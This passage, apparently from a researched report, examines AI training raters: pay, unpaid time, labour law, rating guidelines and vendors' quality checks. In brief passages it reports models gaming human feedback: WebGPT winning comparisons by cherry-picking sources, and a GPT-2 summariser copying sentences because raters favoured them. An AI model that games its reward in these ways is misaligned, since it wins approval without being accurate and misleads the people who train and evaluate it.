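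Pay depends heavily on the type of work. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which covers November 7 to December 4, gives a median of $90 an hour for mathematics and science roles open to US residents, and the same median for safety testing roles open to them. The median for coding was $60 an hour across all countries, according to the same site's *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026). Near the bottom of the market, its *AI Video Evaluator* lists a job judging videos for $12 to $15 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys.

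The choice of platform can matter as much as the rater's profession. The rate card compares the median that each platform advertises in the same field:

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 4.9 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 7.1 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 10 |
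| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 3.7 |
| English-language work | $160 (Alignerr) | $12 (OpenTrain AI) | 13.3 |

Some of these gaps arise because platforms recruit in different countries or want people with different levels of experience. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the typical kind of work.

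International pay figures are patchier. In early December the vendor micro1 advertised $15 to $45 an hour for an English-language expert in Nigeria, and another platform offered $11 for recording expressive speech in Vietnamese. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes Kenyan workers who often earn just a few dollars a day labelling data and moderating content. That figure covers much more than preference comparisons, but it shows that rates collected from adverts in English may be a poor guide to the lowest-paid work.

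A worker in India told AlgorithmWatch about doing preference comparisons on Outlier. The worker compared pairs of AI answers for about five hours a day over three days and earned roughly $20 to $30, or at most about $2 an hour. Outlier then suspended the account for an alleged policy breach and paid the worker nothing.

### From advertised rate to effective wage

US raters report much lower pay than the adverts suggest. The 160 data workers who answered the 2025 survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity had a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. This amounts to $22,620 a year if they work all 52 weeks. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. ZipRecruiter's *Ai Rating Jobs* (2026) gives a higher average for US rating jobs, $27.65 an hour in June 2026, with most workers earning between $20.43 and $33.65.

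The survey reached many search raters and other generalists in mid-2025, while the adverts include many for doctors, lawyers and programmers in late 2026. The gap between $15 and $50 therefore doesn't mean that vendors pay less than a third of what they advertise. A job site also counts each advert once, whether the vendor wants one lawyer for a week or 500 generalists for a year. Some adverts on AITraining.jobs are over a year old, which suggests that vendors use them to build a pool of candidates.

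Job adverts list an hourly rate but seldom the number of hours a rater will get. In October 2025, Mercor said it managed over 30,000 contractors and paid them a combined total of over $1.5 million a day, according to Business Insider. That averages about $50 per contractor per day, which is the advertised pay for one hour. The average hides big differences between contractors with full-time projects and those with none.

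Raters also spend time on the job that nobody pays for. If a rater has P paid hours and U unpaid hours, then:

effective hourly wage = advertised rate × P / (P + U)

In the union survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said their employer paid them when no tasks were available. A rater with the median wage and hours who waits three unpaid hours a week effectively earns $13.59 an hour, or $11.76 if the wait is eight hours.

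Unpaid training can reduce raters' effective hourly pay more than unpaid waiting does. John, a British rater whom AlgorithmWatch interviewed, earned $15 an hour on Outlier. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, so his effective wage was $11.25, below the UK minimum. He once spent two hours preparing for a project that never began. Other Outlier raters estimated that they made about $4 an hour in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany once they counted all their unpaid time. These are individual estimates, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk. But a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, which AlgorithmWatch cites, found that 34% of working time was unpaid.

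To join Mercor, Katya interviewed with an AI system and then waited several weeks for an offer, which required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Mercor cancelled her first project within days of her starting it. A short project spreads the time spent applying and training over fewer paid hours, which can lower the effective wage even if the advertised rate stays the same.

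### Lower rates and cancelled projects

Mercor's Musen project is one of the few cases where the pay for preference comparisons is public. According to Business Insider, the project was for Meta, and contractors' tasks included ranking answers from different models. On November 11, 2025, Mercor told them the project was ending because its scope had changed. Ngo (2025), in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, reports that Mercor soon offered them places on a similar project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21.

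About 5,000 people worked on Musen at its peak, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. Two workers said Mercor justified Nova's lower rate by offering steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours. Someone who had worked 30 hours a week on Musen would need to work just over 39 on Nova to earn the same. Mercor told Business Insider that it makes clear throughout that the work is temporary.

Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed said that projects came to require more work in less time and for less pay. Katya's third project closely resembled her first, but it paid $8 less an hour and also required her to find requests that the model would fail. A retail specialist's time limit per task fell from 8 hours to 5 and then to 3.5. If a task still takes 8 hours and a rater records only 3.5, the effective wage is 44% of the official one. The specialist switched off the timer and asked Copilot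 and ChatGPT to help her write requests that they would fail. Mercor forbids such use of AI because its clients are paying for human work. Tighter limits on paid time can therefore lead a lab to buy AI output that it believes an expert wrote.

Outlier's raters reported a similar decline after Meta invested in Scale AI in 2025 and other large clients paused their work. Five current and former contractors complained of pay cuts, long unpaid training and a shortage of tasks, according to Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*. Breaking Even This Week, a newsletter summarising an investigation from December 2025, gives more extreme figures, with effective pay falling from about $50 an hour to $20 and raters doing 40 hours of unpaid training. After that much training, a rater earning $20 an hour would have to work 120 paid hours to average $15 an hour overall.

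### Whether the law makes vendors pay for the time

In the United States, raters who are employees have a right to the minimum wage and overtime, while independent contractors generally do not. Mercor's guide recommends hiring raters as contractors for most projects because the length of a project is hard to predict. It adds that contractors must be free to decide when and how they work. That freedom is hard to reconcile with software that monitors a rater's screen and managers who dismiss people for exceeding a time limit.

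In December 2024 Steve McKinney, a former rater, sued Scale AI in San Francisco, alleging that the company had misclassified its raters as contractors. According to AlgorithmWatch, his complaint says that training and overtime were unpaid and that he received only part of the $25 an hour he was promised. A San Diego rater sued the following month over overtime and rest periods. In May 2025 another proposed class action accused Surge AI of misclassifying its raters. These complaints give only one side's account, but they match what workers in several countries told AlgorithmWatch.

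Such cases are easier to bring in California than in many other states. California law treats workers as employees unless the company can show that they are free from its control, do work outside its usual business and have an independent trade. A company that sells ratings would struggle to argue that rating is outside its usual business. California also requires employers who use piece rates to pay separately for other time under their control. If raters there were employees, a vendor would have to pay them for compulsory training separately from the fee for each comparison.

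In November 2026 the US Department of Labor issued a final rule changing the federal test for independent contractor status, according to Littler's *Policy Week in Review* (2026). The rule concerns federal wage law and doesn't replace California's stricter test. Employee status also doesn't guarantee good pay or enough time. Google has said the GlobalLogic raters are employees of GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, but the raters still complain about their time limits.

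The European Union has gone further with its Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026. When the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law must presume the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive covers online work done in the EU even if the platform is based elsewhere, so it could apply to Outlier's raters in Portugal and Germany. It also requires that a person, not an algorithm, decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account.

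The directive sets no wage and doesn't specify whether waiting for tasks counts as working time. Each country's employment law governs both once a rater has employee status. A minimum wage for all working time would limit how much pay a rater could lose by checking carefully. For example, at $2 a comparison and a minimum of $15 an hour, the vendor would have to make up the difference whenever comparisons averaged more than 8 minutes. The vendor could respond by allowing more time or by dismissing slow raters sooner.

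## What the guidelines ask raters to check

Guidelines define what makes one answer better than another, so they determine what a rater's choice measures. Suppose answer A to the deposit question gives a limit of 30 days and cites a letting agent's website that gives the same limit, but the law in the tenant's state sets 21 days. Answer B gives a range of 14 to 30 days and cites nothing. A rater who checks whether a source supports each claim will probably choose A. A rater who looks up the statute will probably choose B, and one who judges only clarity could choose either.

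### WebGPT's seven steps

OpenAI's WebGPT was a language model that searched the web, saved passages from the pages it found and cited them in its answers. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, set out a procedure for comparing two of these answers:

1. Read the question. If it makes no sense or shouldn't have an answer, flag it and skip the rest.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
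3. Rate how trustworthy the references are.
4. Mark how well supported each claim is, and how relevant it is to the question.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on coherence, and on how useful their information is at each level of support.
7. Choose the more useful answer overall, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

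A comparison took about ten minutes on average, and the raters earned an hourly wage. Most had at least an undergraduate degree, and all of them went through a paid trial of a few hours.

A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Nakano and colleagues did not require raters to research whether claims were true, because they thought this would be difficult and subjective. For the overall choice, they asked raters to consider, in order, unsupported information, whether the answer dealt with the main question, extra helpful information, coherence, and irrelevant material. In the deposit example this order favours A, since B's range has no source.

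For most of the project, the software required raters to complete every step in only 10% of comparisons. In the rest, they could skip everything except the overall choice. At that rate, about 2,150 of the 21,548 comparisons would have a complete record. The ten-minute average covers both kinds. If the full procedure took 20 minutes, the other comparisons would have averaged just under 9, which is still enough time to read some references. Towards the end, the researchers made the ratings for unsupported information and coherence compulsory in every comparison.

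The reward model learned only from the overall choice, and the researchers merged "much better" with "better" before training. They also tried training it to predict some of the raters' other marks, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. If a rater marked a claim as unsupported and still preferred the answer that contained it, the reward model was still trained to score that answer higher.

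### Supported is not the same as true

Nakano and colleagues had good reasons to ask raters whether a source supports a claim, even though sources can be wrong and some true claims have none. Judging whether a passage supports a claim is much easier than judging whether the claim is true, and clear rules for it are easier to write. Their raters agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of the two people chose a tie.

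However, a model can win comparisons by quoting whichever page a rater will find convincing. The WebGPT researchers acknowledged that their procedure rewarded this cherry-picking. In one example they chose to show a failure, the model answered a question about dreams and wishes by stating that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Similarly, under the "common knowledge" rule, a rater who shares a popular misconception may accept it without a source.

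Whether an answer was supported was still a useful sign of whether it was true. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, the largest WebGPT model gave true answers 75% of the time and did better than GPT-3, the model it was built from. The researchers credited both the search engine's filtering and their instruction to prefer reliable sources, but their results don't show how much each contributed.

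WebGPT used a different standard for one of its evaluations, which compared the model's answers with the highest-voted answers from a Reddit forum. New raters received much shorter instructions and saw the model's answers without references. They compared accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness, and had to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious to them. The instructions also warned that answers might contain subtle errors or made-up information.

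These raters had to judge whether answers were true, but the instructions defined even truth loosely. When the right answer depended on the date, an answer counted as accurate if it had been correct at any time in the previous ten years. For example, a deposit limit that a state replaced eight years ago would still count as accurate.

With short instructions and no references, raters preferred WebGPT's answer to the Reddit answer 69% of the time. With detailed instructions, they preferred it 56% of the time to answers that people had written using the same browser. WebGPT was compared with different answers in each case, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the instructions. Nakano and colleagues considered the 56% result more meaningful. They argued that checking an answer without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine, and that short instructions make it harder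 to know which criteria raters applied.

### Helpful for training, truthful for evaluation

Guidelines also have to cover the choice between a more helpful answer and a more accurate one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work of about 40 raters hired to help train InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The project's guidelines put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when raters ranked answers for training, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

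The evaluation instructions let raters prefer the less truthful or more harmful answer if it was much more helpful, was only slightly worse on truth or harm, and did not concern a "high stakes" subject such as medicine, law, therapy or loan applications. The deposit question is a legal one, so this exception would not apply, and a rater who knew the correct limit should choose B. When labelling for training, the same rater could reasonably choose A because it gives the tenant a definite answer.

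Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. But they put helpfulness first in training because the alternative required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse a request. Different uses carry different risks, and a model that learned to refuse dangerous requests might also start refusing innocent ones.

Accuracy still mattered when raters put helpfulness first, because an answer with an obvious mistake isn't much help. When a task required the model to use only the text in the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. We can't credit the rankings alone for this improvement, because InstructGPT was also trained on example answers that raters had written. Raters could also spot made-up information in these tasks by comparing the answer with the prompt. The deposit question includes no text to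 check against, so a rater who puts helpfulness first is less likely to notice that A is wrong.

The researchers at first had raters mark whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped this because raters had to guess too much about how someone would use the answer. They replaced it with narrower questions that a rater can answer mostly by reading the text, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

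### A rule against favouring length

Researchers can also use guidelines to try to correct a known bias. An earlier OpenAI project had found that the length of a summary strongly affected how people judged its quality. Wu and colleagues therefore asked the raters in their book-summarising project to judge each summary relative to its length. If one summary had 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other had 200, raters were to treat these lengths as budgets and say which summary had used its budget better.

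Suppose the short summary covers four important events and the long one covers six. A rater who wants the most information will choose the long one. Under the budget rule, a rater could reasonably prefer the short one, because it covers four events per 100 tokens and the long one covers three. The rule kept the project's main criteria (coverage of what mattered, accuracy and coherence) but changed how raters weighed coverage.

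Wu and colleagues found that length had an insignificant effect on summary quality in their project. This is consistent with the rule working, but they also capped the length of summaries and don't report comparing these raters with others who worked without the rule.

Bias toward longer answers is unusually easy to correct because raters can see length. A preference for a confident tone is harder to correct. Guidelines can include an instruction to ignore tone, but raters then need another way to judge whether the answer is right, which for a factual question usually means looking something up.

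### How Google told raters to check Bard

The instructions that Google's contractors followed in 2023 allowed for little research. Raters were supposed to look for misleading content using their "current knowledge or quick web search". Alba also quotes a line from the guidelines on judging helpfulness: "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". To judge helpfulness, raters also considered how specific, up to date and coherent an answer was.

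In one worked example, the sample answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983, five years too early. Google's guidelines called this "verifiably incorrect" but minor in the context of the question. Alex Hanna, who worked on AI ethics at Google before becoming research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Alba that it was still troubling for a chatbot to get main facts wrong. She thought this approach would make these tools look accurate when they were not.

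Google's distinction between minor and serious errors is sensible, because a wrong film date matters little to someone asking who Michael Jackson was, while a tenant given the wrong number of days may miss a deadline. But raters have to find an error before they can decide whether it is minor. The guidelines also used the dosage of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, as an example of something raters might judge. A rater who searches quickly may find the usual dose but miss the exception that matters for a particular patient.

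Google also had a task much closer to WebGPT's procedure. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, raters received a question, Bard's answer, and several sentences with their sources. Google warned them that answers often misrepresented the evidence or added information that wasn't in it. Raters can do this task without knowing the subject, but they would approve a claim that repeated a mistake in the source.

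### The 2024 rule against skipping

Guidelines also determine who judges an answer. Until December 2024, raters at GlobalLogic could skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise", for example in coding or mathematics. Google then told GlobalLogic to stop allowing this, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which credits TechCrunch with the original report. Under the new instructions, raters were not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked expertise. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

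One rater objected that skipping was meant to pass the task to someone better qualified. A Google spokesperson said the new wording shouldn't necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only the parts they understood. Google told Engadget that raters also give useful feedback on style and format.

Even if Google used the ratings only for measurement, as its statements suggest, the rule could affect its conclusions. In a hypothetical comparison of an old and a new version of Gemini, 20 of the 100 prompts need an expert. On the other 80, raters prefer the new version half the time. On the 20 specialised prompts, experts would prefer it only 8 times because it makes more mistakes, but non-experts would prefer it 12 times because it is easier to read. The new version would therefore lose overall, with 48 wins, if experts rated the specialised prompts, but win overall, with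 52, if non-experts did.

Google could avoid this by separating the ratings with a note about missing expertise, or by using them only to judge style. If it combined all the ratings into one overall score, the notes would make no difference. Engadget does not report how Google handled the ratings with notes.

Labs also have a reason to limit skips. Raters may skip difficult prompts because those take longer, and if nobody more qualified is available, the lab gets no judgment at all. WebGPT's researchers removed the option to flag bad questions because they felt raters were overusing it. However, their raters had references and could judge whether these supported an answer's claims without being experts.

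### Leaked guidelines from Apple, Meta and Surge AI

In 2025 Search Engine Land obtained Apple's confidential 170-page guidelines for raters, *Preference Ranking V3.3 Vendor*, dated January 27. Raters first assessed whether the user's request was clear and appropriate, then judged the assistant's replies on criteria including truthfulness, harmfulness, conciseness and overall user satisfaction.

Apple revised these rules often. Version 3.1 came out on September 23, 2024 and version 3.2 on November 11, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025), so raters went through three versions in just over four months. Politico reported that Apple updated the guidelines again in March 2025 and presented the update as an attempt to please President Trump. Apple and its subcontractor TransPerfect denied any change in policy, though AppleInsider notes that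 they did not deny updating the guidelines regularly.

Ouyang and colleagues rewrote their guidelines when raters found them confusing. Revisions can improve guidelines, but a dataset collected over several months may then contain choices made under different rules. If a lab doesn't record which version each rater used, a change in the rules will look like disagreement between raters.

Meta's *GenAI: Content Risk Standards* is more than 200 pages long and defined which chatbot behaviours its staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. The Reuters investigation of the leaked document, linked in Willison (2025), reported that the rules had let chatbots give false medical information. An answer can be acceptable under such rules and still deserve to lose a comparison with a better one, but only if the rater has separate instructions to penalise false claims.

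The magazine *Inc.* found safety guidelines from the vendor Surge AI, last updated in July 2024, that covered medical advice, hate speech and violence. Futurism points out that the guidelines leave contractors responsible for difficult decisions that affect the chatbots they work on. All these leaked documents are more than a year old, and the companies may have replaced them.

### What detailed rules cost

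A rater would need about three and a half hours to read 170 pages of guidelines once, at 300 words a page and 240 words a minute. Spread over 500 comparisons, that time adds 25 seconds to each. If the project ends after 50 comparisons, the reading adds more than four minutes to each, nearly all of a five-minute time limit. Every revision adds more reading, and raters also have to look up rules they don't remember.

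Being paid for this time affects whether raters read closely. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 26% of respondents, and 56% of independent contractors, said they weren't paid for training. A rater at the vendor WeLocalize said employers "suggest" training instead of requiring it, to avoid paying for it.

Detailed rules should make raters more consistent, because two people who both know that unsupported claims matter more than coherence have fewer reasons to disagree. Published agreement rates don't show how large this effect is. InstructGPT's training raters agreed 72.6% of the time, close to the 73% for WebGPT, but the tasks and scales differed. A second group of InstructGPT raters, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

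A bad rule can also easily make raters consistent. If a guideline told them always to prefer the longer answer, they would agree almost every time without learning which answer was correct. A rule that rewards supported claims could likewise produce high agreement on a false claim with a convincing source.

Short rules are quicker to read, but raters have to decide how much a small error matters or how long an answer should be, so the result depends more on whom the vendor hires. Short rules can help when a lab wants to know what ordinary users like. Nakano and colleagues chose short instructions for their Reddit comparison partly because they worried that their detailed criteria might not match those of real users.

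### Tasks that raters have no training for

In the same 2025 survey, 87% of respondents said they were regularly assigned tasks for which they lacked adequate training. That figure appears to include everyone except the 13% who said this never happened. It happened several times a day to 20% of respondents, several times a week to another 26%, and at least once a month to a further 37%. The 46% who faced the problem at least several times a week are a more useful measure of everyday work. Like the survey's other percentages, neither the 87% nor the 46% is a reliable estimate for people who do preference comparisons.

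Respondents described guidelines that were unstable and incomplete. An AI fact checker in Florida told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about instructions that were revised three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of poor or unusable work. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that didn't cover the range of answers they rated each day. A worker with a PhD said the company had recruited experts in specific areas of biology but, apart from one task, gave them the same work as everyone else.

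InstructGPT's raters had a better experience. All 19 who answered a voluntary survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. Raters could also ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, including about cases the guidelines did not cover. Bard's raters told Alba that they could contact Google only by leaving a comment on an individual task, and that they did not know where their feedback went.

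## How vendors monitor raters and what the monitoring misses

Vendors usually can't tell whether a rater did the necessary research, such as looking up a statute, so they have to check for signs of careful work. A rater who wants to keep the job has a reason to produce those signs whether or not the work is careful.

### Six common checks

| Check | What the vendor measures | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
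| Entry test | Performance before the job starts | Doing well once, while being watched |
| Gold question | Match with an answer the vendor already has | Getting clear cases right |
| Agreement with other raters | Match with the usual choice | Predicting what others will choose |
| Second reviewer | Whether another worker accepts the judgment | Choices and explanations that look reasonable |
| Time tracking | Minutes per task or activity on screen | Meeting the target and looking busy |
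| Removal from the project | Failures on the other checks | Avoiding attention |

Many platforms let clients screen workers by their record on earlier tasks, but that record can be a poor guide. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes a Mechanical Turk project that admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 97% and had them give yes-or-no labels with short explanations. The researchers read every submission and rejected 1,163 of 2,363 (49.2%), often because the explanation was meaningless or obviously copied.

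High approval rates may only mean that clients seldom reject anything. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* that clients on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, approved 99.7% of ordinary submissions.

Completion time was more informative in the Mechanical Turk project. Workers had up to six minutes for each task and took 2 minutes 20 seconds on average. Approved submissions averaged 3 minutes, so rejected ones must have averaged about 1 minute 40 seconds. A very short time is a reasonable warning sign, although a rater who knows this can leave the page open before submitting.

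Reading every submission is expensive, and reviewers catch only the problems they can see. A second reviewer given two minutes for the deposit question could reject an empty explanation but would have no more time than the rater to look up the law.

### Scale AI's hidden tasks for OpenAI

Scale AI's work on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, is one of the few commercial projects whose quality control both the vendor and the client have described. Raters chose the best of four texts for each prompt. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers had to collect choices about summaries while the model was training, because choices about the original model's summaries alone gave poor results. Scale's raters typically returned judgments on the model's new samples in about 30 minutes.

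Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* describes a requirement for about 5,000 labels an hour with a delay of under 30 minutes. At that rate, the 60,000 comparisons for a summarisation model would take 12 hours. Scale couldn't rely on its usual methods of having several people label the same item and putting work through slow stages of review.

Scale had trusted raters judge some of the tasks and used their answers to create gold questions. Software then hid these among other raters' ordinary tasks and monitored for drops in quality. Scale also gave extra weight to examples meant to counter bias, ran artificial projects to test the system safely, and carried out audits. It says the system filtered out careless and malicious workers, but this is the company's own account and includes no error rates.

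OpenAI's researchers often discovered a drop in data quality only after a training run had finished. They also found that raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the original text. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check. The model learned to copy so heavily that only 2.5% of the sentences in its summaries of news articles were new, compared with 96.7% in summaries written by people.

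Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, up from 6 of 30 before training. But the raters preferred copied text even to the human-written summaries, which the researchers thought were accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

Gold questions like Scale's can catch a rater who clicks at random, but not one who takes a shortcut that the trusted raters also use. If the trusted raters favoured copied summaries, the gold answers would too, and anyone who always chose the copy would pass. Neither company says what the trusted raters preferred, so this may not be why the shortcut persisted.

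The raters also had no quick way to raise an alarm. During one training run, a bug reversed the reward while the researchers were asleep. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the reversed reward trained the model to write nothing else. OpenAI later suggested letting any rater stop a training run, as Toyota's factory workers can stop a production line. It also planned to collect data in large batches between training runs, which would leave more time for quality control.

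### When extra checking pays

A check gives a rater a financial reason to be careful only if:

chance of review × drop in the chance of failing × value of keeping the work > wages lost by checking

Suppose a rater who could earn $15 an hour spends five extra unpaid minutes checking a comparison, giving up $1.25. If the vendor reviews 10% of tasks and the checking lowers the chance of failing a review by 20 percentage points, it lowers the chance of losing the work by 2 percentage points (0.10 × 0.20). The checking then makes financial sense only if keeping the work is worth more than $62.50 to the rater ($1.25 / 0.02), or a little over four hours' pay.

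This assumes that a single failure ends the job. If only one failure in five ends it, the work must be worth more than $312.50. The next table uses the simpler case and shows how much the work must be worth under other conditions.

| Tasks reviewed | Failures fall by 20 points | Failures fall by 5 points | Failures fall by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $125 | $500 | $2,500 |
| 10% | $62.50 | $250 | $1,250 |
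| 50% | $12.50 | $50 | $250 |

The drop in failures depends on what the reviewer can detect. Looking up the statute may greatly improve a rater's answers but lower the chance of failing review by only 1 percentage point if reviewers never look it up themselves. With 10% of tasks reviewed, the work would then have to be worth $1,250 to the rater to justify the lookup. That is nearly three weeks' pay for the median respondent to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, who earned $435 a week. A rater whose project may end within days has much less future pay to lose.

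Time limits can outweigh the incentive to check carefully. A vendor can time every task even if it reviews only 10% of them. In the example, five minutes of checking lowers the risk of removal by 2 percentage points. If those five minutes put the rater over the time limit, and running over raises the risk by 3 points, the rater is more likely to keep the job by hurrying, even on full hourly pay.

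### A model in which careless raters flip coins

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, ask how many judgments a company must inspect to tell whether a rater is careful. In their model, a rater judges a share q of comparisons carefully and flips a coin for the rest. Careful people can still disagree, so p is the probability that a careful rater prefers answer A. If e is the probability that an expert prefers A, then:

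P(rater agrees with expert) = 1/2 + 2q(p − 1/2)(e − 1/2)

When p and e are both 95%, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time and a rater who guesses at random agrees 50% of the time, so a few comparisons are enough to tell them apart. When p and e are both 60%, the careful rater agrees only 52% of the time, so an expert would have to check a great many comparisons to tell the two raters apart.

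The researchers estimated p for real comparisons from the preference probabilities in four datasets or from models trained to predict preferences. For three of the datasets, a company would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 of a rater's judgments to reduce the risk of a wrong verdict to a reasonable level. The fourth would require far fewer because its preferences were clearer. These figures are optimistic because they come from a lower bound on the error that applies even to an inspector who knows the true p for every comparison.

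If a rater makes 1,000 judgments a week, an expert might have to repeat several hundred of them to check the rater's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that a company that could afford this could simply hire the experts to do the rating, though it would then need a way to assess the experts.

They propose showing the same rater some comparisons twice. The chance of making the same choice both times is:

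P(same choice) = 1/2 + q(1 − d)/2

Here d allows for careful raters who change their minds. If d is 0.02, a fully careful rater repeats 99% of choices, one who is careful 80% of the time repeats about 89%, and one who always chooses at random repeats 50%. The test doesn't require an expert, and in the model it works equally well when people disagree about which answer is better.

The test relies on careless raters choosing at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer would make the same choice every time and score 100%, higher than the fully careful rater. Repeated comparisons can therefore detect random error but not a consistent shortcut. Raters who recognise a repeated task can also copy their earlier choice. The model also treats a rater as equally likely to be careful on every comparison, although a rater under time pressure is more likely to guess on long or difficult ones.

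The study then asks how a company should turn the results into pay. It compares a fixed bonus for passing with pay that rises in proportion to the rater's average score. Raters in the model dislike risk, know the pay rule and can choose any level of care, but each further improvement costs them at least as much effort as the last. The researchers measure how far the company falls short of what it could achieve if it could observe care directly. With n inspected judgments, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to:

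- 1/√(n log n) with a bonus
- 1/n with proportional pay

Inspecting 400 judgments instead of 100 would cut the shortfall to about 44% of its original size with a bonus and 25% with proportional pay. With more inspection, luck affects the result less, so a rater working for a bonus can let their effort drop closer to the pass mark. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that no pay rule shrinks the shortfall at a faster rate than proportional pay.

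The simulations that illustrate this rest on assumptions about how much raters value money and dislike effort. Real raters might find other ways to raise their scores. For example, if a vendor paid raters for repeating their choices consistently, a rater who always picked the longer answer would earn the maximum.

### Gold questions chosen by a reward model

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same team, covers how to choose gold questions and extends the earlier result for bonuses to a wider range of rating models. One of these models multiplies the difference between two answers' scores in the Bradley-Terry formula by the rater's level of care, from 0 to 1. If answer A scores 2 points more than answer B, a fully careful rater chooses A 88% of the time, a half-careful one 73% and a careless one 50%.

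The researchers conclude that a gold question should have a nearly certain answer and look like an ordinary task. If careful people disagree about the answer, a wrong choice says little about care. If the question stands out, raters can be careful on that question alone. To find suitable questions, the researchers run a reward model on existing comparisons and calculate:

certainty = 2 × |P(A beats B) − 1/2|

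Researchers measured a reward model's certainty about each comparison as the difference between the probabilities it gave the two answers. This difference is 0 when the model gives each answer a 50% chance and 0.98 when it gives one answer 99%. They selected the comparisons with the highest certainty and suggested that human experts could then review them. They tested the method on six preference datasets, one of which used GPT-4's ratings. Among the most certain 10% of comparisons, the reward model's prediction matched the recorded preference over 90% of the time in most of the datasets.

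The number of gold questions matters because raters can pass by luck. A rater who flips a coin has a 25% chance of getting two out of two right, but only about a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight out of ten. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred questions, and warn that raters can cheat more easily when there are few.

Their own experiment used only two gold questions per person. They recruited 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons. Half the raters saw two gold questions selected using the reward model, which gave the correct answers a probability above 0.9999. The other half saw the same two questions, each with an added sentence that identified it as an attention check and told them which answer to choose. Everyone received a base payment, and those who got both gold questions right received a bonus of half that amount.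 The researchers measured accuracy on the other seven comparisons, whose answers were also fairly clear.

| Type of gold question | Accuracy of raters who got both right | Accuracy of other raters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Labelled as an attention check | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The unlabelled questions separated better raters from worse ones more clearly, as the theory predicts. But the extra 4.1 points amount to less than a third of one question per rater, and with 45 people in each half this could easily be chance. The experiment gives some support to gold questions as a way to sort raters, but it can't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it.

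### Errors that near-certain gold questions miss

Gold questions chosen for certainty are poor tests for errors that are hard to see. A reward model learns from earlier raters, so its most confident predictions tend to be on comparisons where the better answer was obvious to them. In one of the experiment's comparisons, the user asked for a company chairman's home address. One answer gave an address and the other said public listings had none. Raters could see which was safer without knowing whether the address was real.

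This kind of test could miss the error in the deposit question, or even penalize raters who catch it. Suppose nearly all earlier raters chose answer A because it named a statute, although it gave the wrong number of days. A reward model trained on similar choices could assign a probability close to 100% that A is better, and the vendor might then use A as the gold answer. A rater who looked up the law and chose B would fail the test.

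Experts can make harder gold questions without relying on earlier raters. A lawyer could write a correct answer, then make a wrong one by copying it and changing only the number of days. A rater would have to know the law or look it up to do better than chance. If a lawyer took 20 minutes per question at $90 an hour, 50 questions would cost $1,500. The vendor would have to replace the questions whenever raters began sharing the answers.

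Such questions could also show that a time limit is too short. If even careful raters often get them wrong under a five-minute limit, a vendor that removes those raters is punishing them for its own deadline. The vendor would learn more by giving some raters the same questions with no limit.

### Predicting what other raters will choose

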